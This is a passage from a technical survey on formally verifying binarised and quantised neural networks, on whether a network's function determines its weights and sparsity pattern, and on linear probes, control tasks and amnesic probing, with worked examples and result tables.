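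The products add up to 1, which is not negative, so the neuron outputs +1. A product is +1 exactly when the value and the weight agree. Three of the five pairs agree, so the sum is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. The neuron therefore outputs +1 if at least three of the five pairs agree. Researchers call this a cardinality constraint, a condition on how many statements in a list are true.

Binarised networks usually also contain some ordinary real numbers. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's sum, using four constants per neuron, before the neuron takes its sign. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a network with these constants can still be translated exactly. The weighted sum of +1s and −1s is always a whole number, so the program can combine the bias and the four constants into one threshold and round it to a whole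 number without changing the output. In one of their examples, a neuron has weights 1 and −1, a bias of −0.5 and normalisation constants of 0.12, −0.1, 2 and 0.1. The neuron's calculation reduces to "the first input is true or the second is false".

The encoding expresses a count in pure logic using a statement r(i, j), which is true when at least j of the first i conditions hold. It is true if r(i − 1, j) is true, or if condition i holds and r(i − 1, j − 1) is true. Repeating this for every neuron and joining the results gives one Boolean formula for the whole network. A SAT (satisfiability) solver then searches for values that make the formula true, or proves that there are none.

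Narodytska and colleagues also give a formula that is true when two networks produce different outputs for the same valid input. They suggest using it to check whether an altered network still matches the original, and the query about a single weight is a special case. But their experiments tested only robustness, meaning that small changes to an image do not change its label.

The network they tested reads handwritten digits and has hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. Its formulas contained about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. When each pixel could change by at most 1 brightness level, the solver settled 180 of 200 images within the 300-second limit, taking 77 seconds on average. They also tried splitting the formula after the first layer. In this version, the solver generates a candidate output for that layer and checks whether the remaining layers could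 turn it into a wrong label. If not, the solver identifies the cause and rules out every other candidate that fails for the same reason. This was faster on average but settled only 171 of the images.

These queries concern inputs close to one image. Cheng and colleagues asked about every possible input, such as whether a network could confidently classify the same picture as both a stop sign and a priority-road sign. For a network with 2,352 binary inputs and three hidden layers of 500 neurons, the solver took 31 minutes to prove that no input could score at least 95% for two signs at once. When they lowered the threshold to 60%, the solver gave no answer within 90 minutes. They suspect that 60% is close to the point where the answer changes, which makes the search especially hard.

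Neurons in the same layer often have identical weights on some of their inputs, so Cheng and colleagues let them share part of the count. This cut the solving time by half or more in most cases. They could also handle hidden layers of 1,000 neurons in just under 10 minutes, where the plain method ran out of memory. For those larger networks, the solver found inputs that broke the rule but did not prove that any rule held.

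### Integer programming and networks trained for the solver

Integer programming, an alternative to pure logic, describes the network with linear inequalities and requires some variables to be whole numbers. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) gives each neuron a variable β that is 0 or 1, and sets the neuron's output to 1 − 2β. If the sum entering the neuron lies between l and u, the inequalities l·β ≤ sum ≤ u·(1 − β) force β to be 0 when the sum is positive and 1 when it is negative. This method also works for networks in which only some values are binary. In the experiments of Narodytska and colleagues, a version that used only whole numbers solved up to 30% fewer problems than the Boolean formulas.

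Lazarus and Kochenderfer report that binarised aircraft-collision controllers are about 20 times faster to verify than full-precision ones. They appear to have compared the 41.4 seconds needed to prove that the full-precision network satisfies a rule with the 2.4 seconds needed to find a violation in a binarised one. Verifying the binarised controller that satisfied the rule took 5.7 seconds, about seven times faster than the full-precision network.

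Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, changed both the solver and the training. Their solver handles each cardinality constraint directly instead of expanding it into thousands of clauses, which alone made verification more than a hundred times faster. Their networks also allow weights of zero, which drop out of the constraints, so a sparser network gives a smaller verification problem.

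The location of the zeros also matters. Jia and Rinard compared two ways of producing zeros in a digit classifier. The classifier had two convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at many positions in the image, followed by two ordinary layers. The first method set a weight to zero when its absolute value fell below a cut-off. The second gave each weight a separate trainable mask.

| | Cut-off | Mask |
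|---|---|---|
| Zeros in the whole network | 81% | 84% |
| Zeros in the first convolutional layer | 16% | 91% |
| Zeros in the second convolutional layer | 40% | 90% |
| Average solving time | 756 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 97.4% |

The total number of zeros was almost the same, but each non-zero weight in a convolutional layer appears in many constraints. Overall sparsity is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a network is to check.

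Larger networks needed a further change, so Jia and Rinard added a training penalty that keeps the thresholds in the constraints low. A neuron that needs only two or three true conditions is easier to reason about than one that needs 150. The penalty made solving faster by producing a different and less accurate network. For a larger digit classifier, the average solving time fell from 2,443 seconds to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, from 53.9% to 35.2%.

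| Work | Network | Question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Traffic signs, 1,500 hidden neurons | Can any input score at least 95% for two signs? | 31 minutes |
| Narodytska and colleagues | Digits, 500 hidden neurons | Can a change of 1 brightness level per pixel alter the label? | 77 seconds on average, 180 of 200 images settled |
| Jia and Rinard | Digits, four convolutional and three ordinary layers | Can a change of 10% of the brightness range per pixel alter the label? | 0.11 seconds on average, all images settled |
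| Lazarus and Kochenderfer | Digits, black-and-white input | The same as Jia and Rinard | 0.22 seconds on average, all images settled |

Jia and Rinard also point out that binarised networks avoid a rounding problem in verification, because counting agreements between inputs and weights is exact. Verifiers for real-valued networks usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round after every operation. A network that a verifier has declared robust can therefore still misclassify an adversarial input.

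None of these experiments tested individual weights, but their run times suggest roughly how long that would take. The network of Narodytska and colleagues has about 198,000 weights, none of them zero. At 77 seconds per query, one query for each weight would take about 177 days. One of Jia and Rinard's sparse digit networks has about 18,000 non-zero parameters, so at one second per query the total would be about five hours. Both estimates are probably too low, because a query about a weight involves two copies of the network and must cover all inputs, not only those close to one image.

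### Compiling a network so that its inputs can be counted

A SAT solver answers one question at a time. Compilation first converts the network into a structure that makes many questions quick to answer. The simplest such structure is a binary decision diagram, which tests the inputs in a fixed order, follows one branch for 0 and another for 1, and merges branches that lead to the same results. Once the diagram is built, one can quickly check whether a given input ever affects the output and count the combinations of input values that produce a 1. However, the diagram may be too large to build.

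The precision of the weights strongly affects the size of a neuron's diagram. Shi and colleagues note that deciding whether a neuron ignores one of its inputs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers, however, the time to build the diagram is at most proportional to the number of inputs times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Shi and colleagues also trained single neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones and kept different numbers of digits in the weights. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with each further digit, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory.

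Shi and colleagues also compiled entire networks, using a more compact relative of the decision diagram. These networks take black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, and their neurons output 0 or 1, though their weights are ordinary real numbers. One network, which separates zeros from ones with 98.7% accuracy, became a structure with 5,900 nodes. It showed that a block of pixels near the middle of the image never affected the answer. Those pixels fed only one output of the second layer, and that output never changed the final neuron's result. The final neuron's weight on that output is therefore unused on all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, whatever its value. The weights of the filter that computes that output are still used, because the network applies them at other positions too.

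The compiled structure also gave exact explanations of individual classifications. For one image of a zero, three white pixels guaranteed the label, whatever the other 253 pixels contained. Shi and colleagues set the others to look like a one, and the network still classified the image as a zero. The explanation is easy to read and correct for every image with those three white pixels, but it has little to do with what makes a digit a zero.

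Counting inputs shows how often a behaviour occurs as well as whether it can occur. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds diagrams for binarised networks with up to 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, and counts exactly how many inputs in a chosen region receive the wrong label. An earlier method, which learned the diagram by querying the network, handled up to 5 hidden neurons and 64 inputs. BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times faster than a competing tool that only estimated the counts.

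The same technique could compare a network with a copy that has one weight removed, giving the share of inputs on which that weight matters. This share could be misleading, because most possible images are visual noise. Shi and colleagues calculated how many pixels must change before a network changes its answer. For one network, the average was 11.8 over all possible images but 4.5 over real test images.

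### Verification of quantised networks in 2026

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) examines how hard it is to decide whether some input that meets one set of conditions produces an output that meets another. It proves that this problem is NP-complete for networks with fixed precision, as it is for networks with exact fractional weights. Cheng and colleagues had already proved the same for binarised networks. One run of the network is enough to confirm a violating input, but no known method is guaranteed to quickly find one or show that none exists.

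In 2021, Henzinger and colleagues proved that one version of the problem for quantised networks is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. This suggested that quantised networks were harder still. Alsmann and colleagues argue that the extra difficulty comes not from quantisation but from the language used to state the conditions, which can refer to individual bits. Their own results suggest that the language is only part of the reason. With fixed precision, the problem stays NP-complete even in that language, and the 2021 result applies when the number of bits is a separate part of the problem.

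Quantisation therefore doesn't remove the worst cases. Jia and Rinard achieved their speed because they trained their networks to avoid such cases, but someone who receives a network from others can't assume it was trained this way.

*SimCert* (2026) concerns probabilistic certificates that a compressed network behaves like the original, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses the error that quantisation introduces.

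These methods are still far from handling ternary language models. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* reports the accuracy of BitNet b1.58 models with up to 3.9 billion parameters, whereas the traffic-sign networks have a few thousand hidden neurons at most. BitNet b1.58 also keeps activations at 8 bits, so its neurons add up numbers with up to 256 possible values and can't be described by a simple count of agreements. Its attention layers multiply activations by one another, which the encodings above do not cover.

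### Proofs about behaviour and proofs about weights

A robustness proof covers many inputs while the weights stay fixed. Its result would also hold for any other network that computes the same function, so it can't show which weights the network uses. For example, unit h1 alone passes every behavioural test that the four-unit network passes on inputs from 0 to 1. To find out whether the network uses a weight, the outsider has to compare the network with an altered copy. Certificates for circuits in ReLU networks, such as those of Hadad and colleagues, also rely on such a comparison.

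A whole network can be compiled into a decision diagram. Once the order of the inputs is fixed, every Boolean function has exactly one fully simplified diagram. Two networks that compute the same function therefore produce the same diagram even if their weights differ, so the diagram alone cannot be used to tell which network it came from. An outsider can still test a weight by setting it to zero, compiling the network again and comparing the two diagrams. If the diagrams are identical, the weight is unused on every input they cover.

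## Whether a network's function determines its active parameters

Mathematicians call the positions of a network's non-zero weights its support. Suppose an outsider opens the file of a sparse network and finds 10,000 non-zero weights. They can conclude that the network's behaviour requires those particular weights only if no other network with the same behaviour has a different support.

Whether a network's function determines its active parameters is a question of parameter identifiability. Parameters are identifiable from a function if any two networks that compute it have the same parameters, up to harmless changes. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls a group of harmless changes complete if it accounts for every case in which different parameters give the same function.

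### Harmless changes

Reordering the hidden units of a layer, known as a permutation, works for any activation function.

For every positive c, ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t), so multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, 3·ReLU(2x − 4) equals 6·ReLU(x − 2).

Tanh is a smooth S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1. Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), the network's function stays the same if a tanh unit's bias and all the weights into and out of the unit change sign. For example, 3·tanh(2x − 4) equals −3·tanh(4 − 2x).

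| Change | Effect on zeros | With quantised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Zeros move with their unit | Always possible |
| Positive scaling (ReLU) | None | Possible only if the new values are also permitted |
| Sign flip (tanh) | None | Possible if −w is permitted whenever w is |

None of these changes turns a zero weight into a non-zero one or the reverse. If no other changes preserved a network's function, the function would determine L0 exactly and the support up to the order of the units. Quantisation rules out most scalings. When every weight must be −1, 0 or 1, a single unit can be scaled only by a factor of 1.

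### Tanh networks

Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for a minimal tanh network with one hidden layer, permuting hidden units and flipping their signs are the only ways to change the parameters without changing the function. A network is minimal if no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. Every hidden unit in a minimal network must therefore affect the output and respond to the input, and no two may have incoming weights and biases that are identical or exactly opposite.

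In Vlačić and Bölcskei's proof (*Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, 2020), the input t can be a complex number. tanh(ωt + θ) then becomes infinite at evenly spaced points in a vertical column. The column's horizontal position is −θ/ω and the gap between neighbouring points is π/|ω|, which together determine ω and θ up to a shared sign. Unless two units are copies or mirror images of each other, their infinities cannot all cancel, so each unit affects the function.

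In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel proved uniqueness for deep tanh networks, but their conditions exclude sparse networks because every weight must be non-zero. They also exclude coarse quantisation, because the ratio of two weights leading from one unit to different units in the next layer must not equal any fraction p/q in which q is at most 100 times the square of that layer's width. Even for a layer of two units the limit is 400, so weights stored as 8-bit integers, whose ratios have smaller denominators, always break the condition.

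Vlačić and Bölcskei removed these restrictions. They treat a network as a graph with an edge for each non-zero weight and allow any pattern of edges. Every hidden unit must lead to an output, and no two units may have the same inputs with weights and biases that are equal or exact negatives of each other. If two tanh networks meet these conditions and compute the same function on all inputs, they differ only in the order of their units and in sign flips.

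An outsider can check both conditions from the file. Deleting a disconnected unit or merging two copies of a unit always lowers L0, so a tanh network with the smallest possible L0 must already meet them. Minimising L0 therefore determines the support of a tanh network.

The result depends on exact equality. On inputs from 0 to 1, 100·tanh(0.01x) differs from 50·tanh(0.01x) + 25·tanh(0.02x) by less than 0.0001, yet one network has two non-zero weights and the other has four. A test with any realistic tolerance would treat them as the same function. Vlačić and Bölcskei also point out that ambiguity can only increase if the outsider knows the function on just part of its domain, such as a finite set of training examples.

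### Reading a ReLU network from its kinks

A ReLU unit is easier to detect from the network's output, because the output normally changes slope where the unit's sum crosses zero. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) calls the set of inputs where the sum is zero the unit's boundary. In a network with two inputs, the boundary of a first-layer unit is a straight line. For example, the unit ReLU(x1 + 2x2 − 4) has the boundary x1 + 2x2 = 4, and this equation gives the weights and bias up to a common factor.

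Boundaries in deeper layers can bend, and the bends reveal the weights between hidden units. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), and a unit in the second layer has the sum

w·ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1

When x1 is negative, this sum is zero along the flat line x2 = 1. When x1 is positive, it is zero along x2 = 1 − w·x1. The boundary's slope therefore changes by −w at x1 = 0. If w is 0.5, the slope changes from 0 to −0.5.

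Rolnick and Körding prove that the boundaries determine the architecture, and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to permutation and scaling. They assume the following:

- The network is fully connected.
- The function changes slope at every boundary. This fails, for example, where a whole later layer is silent.
- The boundaries of any two connected units intersect.
- The network does not belong to an exceptional set of measure zero, which means that weights drawn at random from a continuous range would have no chance of landing in it.

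They also turned the proof into an algorithm that uses only the network's outputs. It searches along lines through the input space for changes in slope, then fits boundaries to the points it finds. In experiments, it recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) lists several later attempts at this kind of reconstruction.

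The exception for measure-zero sets is important for sparse and quantised networks. Networks with at least one weight exactly at zero form a set of measure zero, so the theorem could be true even if its conclusion were false for every one of them. The same applies to quantised networks, because a fixed architecture with a few permitted weight values allows only finitely many networks. In the example, w = 0 makes the deeper boundary cross x1 = 0 without bending. Rolnick and Körding's method treats two units as sharing a layer if their boundaries cross this way, so here it would wrongly place them in the same layer.

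### How many ReLU networks are identifiable

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, consider architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture, they construct a network whose function determines its parameters up to permutation and scaling. Permutation and scaling are therefore the only changes that preserve the function of every network with that architecture. Individual networks may allow other function-preserving changes, and Rolnick and Körding show that the set of ReLU networks with these extra symmetries has positive measure.

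*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends the result to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. Each of these architectures has an open set of identifiable parameters, so a network in the set remains identifiable after any sufficiently small change to its weights. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, and the theorem does not establish what share of the networks within an architecture is identifiable.

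The proof relies on "generic" parameters, and a network's parameters are not generic if even one weight between two hidden layers is exactly zero. A sparse network may still be identifiable, but an outsider cannot use the theorem to tell whether it is.

Local identifiability, a weaker property than uniqueness, means that no other network with nearby parameters computes the same function, apart from rescaled copies. In *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021), Stock and Gribonval study it by describing a network through the products of weights along paths from input to output. Rescaling multiplies one weight on a path by c and divides the next by c, so the products do not change. Stock and Gribonval give conditions for local identifiability in deep networks, and necessary and sufficient conditions for networks with one hidden layer. *Parameter identifiability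 of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two networks with the same number of units in each layer must match up to permutation and scaling if they agree on a stated set of inputs.

Grillo and Montúfar also count how many independent ways the function can change when the parameters change slightly. The maximum is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one free scaling factor. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, so it has at most 10 independent changes. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) explains that the number can be lower at a particular set of parameters, and that the shortfall measures how redundant the parameters are there.

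### Redundant units and exact cancellations

The four-unit network from the beginning can compute the same function with different weights because some of its units are redundant. Units h1, h2 and h4 are copies of one another, so their outgoing weights can be any three numbers that add up to 1. The file has 1, 1 and −1, but 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would give the same function on every input. If x must lie between 0 and 1, h3 always outputs 0 and its outgoing weight can take any value. Minimising L0 would remove this ambiguity by keeping one of the three copies and deleting h3. The choice of copy affects only the order of the units.

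Deleting every redundant unit is not always enough. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives two networks with three hidden units each:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) + ReLU(−x1 − 1) + ReLU(−x2 − 1) − 6

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(2 − x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + 1) + ReLU(x2 + 1) − 10

The networks f and g compute the same function. At (3, 2), for instance, f is 3 + 0 + 0 − 6 and g is 0 + 4 + 3 − 10, so both equal −3. They agree everywhere because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so subtracting g from f leaves (x1 + x2 − 2) + (−x1 − 1) + (−x2 − 1) + 4, which is zero. No unit is redundant, since the function has kinks along three different lines and each needs its own unit. Yet neither permutation nor positive scaling turns one network into the other.

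The two networks have the same support, so only the parameter values are ambiguous. This ambiguity also requires the incoming weights to cancel exactly, which is common when weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1 but almost never happens when they are drawn at random from a continuous range. In deeper networks, parameters can be redundant even when no unit is, and this need not be a rare coincidence. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of networks in which no unit can be removed, but the parameters can vary continuously without changing the function.

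Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a complete set of rules for converting between ReLU networks that compute the same function. The rules come from Łukasiewicz logic, which allows truth values anywhere from 0 to 1. Its version of "or" is x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y), which a ReLU unit can compute as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). Apart from degenerate cases, two ReLU networks with whole-number weights agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when these rules can transform one into the other in finitely many steps. Fractional and real weights need additional rules, and scaling is a separate rule only in those cases.

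One rule is that (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z equals x ⊕ (y ⊕ z). A network for the left side combines x and y first, whereas one for the right side combines y and z first. The two networks have different supports, and no change confined to a single hidden layer converts one network into the other.

Zhang and Bölcskei also give an example that holds for every real x:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

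The networks ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) compute the same function. Both return x when it is between 0 and 1, 0 when it is lower, and 1 when it is higher. The first network has two hidden layers and the second has one. Each has five non-zero parameters, counting weights and biases, and all of them are 1 or −1. The two networks therefore can't be distinguished by counting non-zero parameters or by restricting parameters to −1, 0 and 1.

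An older paper, *On the equivalence of two-layered perceptrons with binary neurons*, proves that the function of a network with two-valued units determines its weights, up to some obvious symmetries, in the limit where the inputs far outnumber the hidden units. The proof requires each hidden unit to depend on every input, which excludes sparse networks.

### Two smallest networks for one function

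Two networks that compute the same function with the same number of layers and units can still differ in which parameters are nonzero. Let M be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which maps (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x2). A network with two linear layers of two units each can compute M by using M as the weights of one layer and the identity matrix as the weights of the other, so the nonzero off-diagonal weight can be in either layer.

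| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | M | identity |
| Second layer | identity | M |
| Non-zero weights | 3 + 2 | 2 + 3 |
| Output without ReLU | (x1 + x2, x2) | (x1 + x2, x2) |
| Output with ReLU in between | (ReLU(x1 + x2), ReLU(x2)) | (ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), ReLU(x2)) |
| With ReLU, at (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| With ReLU, at (1, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) |

Five non-zero weights is the minimum at this width. Because M is invertible, both layers must be invertible, and an invertible 2 × 2 matrix has at least two non-zero entries. If both layers had exactly two, their product M would have two, but it has three. A and B therefore both have the smallest possible L0. Reordering the hidden units cannot turn A into B, because it doesn't change the number of non-zero weights in each layer.

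Without ReLU, A and B agree on every input. With ReLU, they agree whenever x1 and x2 are both zero or positive. An outsider who knows the function only on those inputs cannot tell which network computed it, and minimising L0 does not help. If negative inputs are also possible, the outsider can tell the networks apart by where the output bends, which is along the line x1 + x2 = 0 for A and along x1 = 0 for B. Each is then the only ReLU network of this shape that computes its function, up to permutation and scaling.

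Inside a deep network, however, a layer often receives only non-negative numbers, because its inputs come from an earlier ReLU layer. Suppose the earlier layer computes ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2) and passes the results to A or B. The two complete networks agree on every real input. Each has seven non-zero weights, the minimum for that number of layers and units, but their supports differ. One hidden layer could compute this function, so the ambiguity comes from a layer that the network does not need.

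Attention layers have the same problem even when inputs are unrestricted. In the basic design, the strength of a link between two tokens depends on the query and key matrices only through their product. If that product is M, the three non-zero weights can belong to either matrix. Designs that alter the queries or keys before combining them may remove some of this freedom. Grillo and Montúfar note that researchers have only recently begun classifying the symmetries of transformers.

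A narrower range of inputs creates further ambiguity. If a unit's two inputs are always equal, incoming weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same sum, and minimising L0 leaves a tie between the first two. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) proves a general rule for units whose inputs are confined to a subspace and whose mask fixes some weights while leaving others adjustable. Two sets of weights give the same sums exactly when the difference between them, restricted to the adjustable weights, has no component along the directions in which the inputs vary. In the example, the first weight is therefore unique if the mask fixes the second at zero. A known mask can make a weight identifiable, but this doesn't rule out other masks.

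### What sparse regression can recover

The hope that sparsity will reveal the right parameters often comes from linear regression, where the theory is much stronger. A linear regression predicts each outcome as a weighted sum of features. Suppose the data contain no noise and at most s of the true weights are non-zero. If two different lists of weights, each with at most s non-zero entries, both fitted the data exactly, their difference would have at most 2s non-zero entries and would predict zero for every observation.

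Two different lists of weights, each with at most s nonzero entries, cannot produce the same outputs if every set of 2s feature columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021), in *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization*, cite this as a classical condition that is necessary and sufficient for recovering every such list. It requires at least 2s observations.

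Two observations of three features might give the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any two of these are independent, so the condition holds for s = 1. If the outcomes are 2 and 2, the only solution with a single non-zero weight is (0, 0, 2). The condition fails for s = 2, and outcomes of 2 and 3 have three solutions with two non-zero weights: (2, 3, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (−1, 0, 3). With noisy data, recovery by L1 regularisation also requires the true weights to be large enough to detect and the irrelevant features not to be too closely correlated with the relevant ones.

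The features in a regression are known, but the features that reach a network's second layer are activations that depend on the first layer's unknown weights. Zheng and colleagues study the simplest version of this problem, in which a known matrix is the product of two unknown sparse matrices. They ask when the factors are unique up to permutation and scaling.

They show that, apart from degenerate cases, this is equivalent to asking whether each hidden unit's contribution to the product is unique. In the example with M, the contributions are not unique. Network A has one unit that sends x1 + x2 to the first output and another that sends x2 to the second. In network B, one unit sends x1 to the first output and the other sends x2 to both.

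Zheng and colleagues first find the support, then the values. They give a sufficient condition for the values to be unique when the support is fixed in advance, and an algorithm that checks this condition and computes the values. In the example, if the first layer can have non-zero weights only on its diagonal, B is the only solution up to scaling. Finding the support is harder, but they give sufficient conditions for this step that hold for sparse factorisations of some well-known matrices, including the discrete Fourier transform matrix. But these theorems cover only linear layers, and someone who trains a network by minimising L0 doesn't usually know the support beforehand.

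Results about inputs are more encouraging for networks with non-linear units. If a function depends on an input, every network that computes the function must have a path of non-zero weights from that input to the output. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) proves that a suitable penalty can find the relevant inputs of a tanh network with one hidden layer and one output. The method is consistent, meaning that the chance of selecting exactly the right inputs approaches 1 as the data grow.

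Ordinary L1 regularisation is poorly suited to removing inputs because an input drops out only when all its outgoing weights reach zero, and L1 penalises each weight separately. Group Lasso instead penalises the combined size of all the weights leaving an input, so they tend to reach zero together. The adaptive version trains the network twice. In the second round, it divides each input's penalty by a power of that input's combined weight size from the first round. If the power is 1 and two inputs have sizes of 2 and 0.1, the penalty on the second is 20 times as strong as the penalty on the first.

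*Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that feature selection is consistent for a wide class of deep networks when Group Lasso is used for the first round, and reports further evidence that Group Lasso alone may be inconsistent. A function is analytic if a power series describes it near every point. Tanh is analytic, but ReLU is not, because of its kink at zero. The theorem covers which inputs matter and does not determine which weights between the hidden units carry their effect.

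## What probes reveal about internal structure

Even when a network's function doesn't determine its weights, an outsider with the model file can get more evidence by using probes to test what information the activations carry. Probing requires no change to training, so it works on ordinary dense models with billions of parameters. But probes only describe activations, so finding out which parameters the network uses takes a further step.

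### Training a linear probe

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a language model's activations carry each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The experimenter runs the model on sentences that people have already labelled and records the list of activations, h, at each word. A linear probe then calculates a probability for every label:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

Each row of A gives a weighted sum of the activations for one label, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts A and b until the correct labels receive high probabilities. With 45 labels and 768 activations per word, as in the smaller version of BERT, A and b contain 34,605 numbers, while that version of BERT has 110 million. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio's 2017 work as an influential early example of the method.

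If a linear probe has high accuracy on new sentences, a linear formula can decode the property from the activations, but the information may be present even when accuracy is low. For example, if two activations are each 0 or 1 and the property holds when exactly one of them is 1, no linear probe gets all four cases right, but a probe with hidden units can.

Accuracy on held-out data can carry a statistical guarantee. Suppose the experimenter fixes the probe and then tests it on n examples drawn independently from some population of inputs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured accuracy is far from the accuracy over the whole population:

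P(|measured − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

On 10,000 examples, a probe's measured accuracy has at least a 95% chance of being within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. If the experimenter tests 100 probes on those examples and reports the best, the margin grows to 2.0 points.

This guarantee holds for a network of any size. It covers the average accuracy of one probe on one version of the network, for inputs drawn in the same way as the test examples. It does not cover accuracy on any particular input or on other kinds of text, or what the network does with the information. Words in the same sentence are not independent, so n should be the number of sentences or documents, not words.

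### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity may learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each distinct word a random part-of-speech label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

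Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, using about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small advantage may come from memorising words. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang measured accuracy on the same data they used to decide when to stop training, so the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality doesn't strictly apply to these figures.

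*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language, because it gives "love" only one label when the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored about 94% on real labels and 74% on random ones. By selectivity it was the worst of the probes compared, but a comparison with randomly initialised models had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe together, so that a probe's complexity adds to the total.

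Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as the check on whether a probe reflects the representation, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Its probes predict whether patching with a given hidden state (copying it from one run of the model into another) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions in the text, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models.

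### Removing what a probe finds

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the property it detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the model's activations and checking whether BERT could still predict words.

Their deletion method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier for the property and removes the directions that the classifier uses. If w is such a direction, scaled to length 1, the method replaces the activations h with h − (w·h)w. For w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), w·h is 2.6 and the new activations are (1.44, −1.08), which score zero along w. The method then trains another classifier on the new activations, and repeats until a classifier scores at most one point higher than always guessing the most common label. As a control, the experimenters removed the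 same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
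| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last row shows a property that a probe can decode but the output barely depends on. A probe predicted whether a word started a phrase far more accurately than chance, but deleting that information from BERT's final layer left word prediction as accurate as before.

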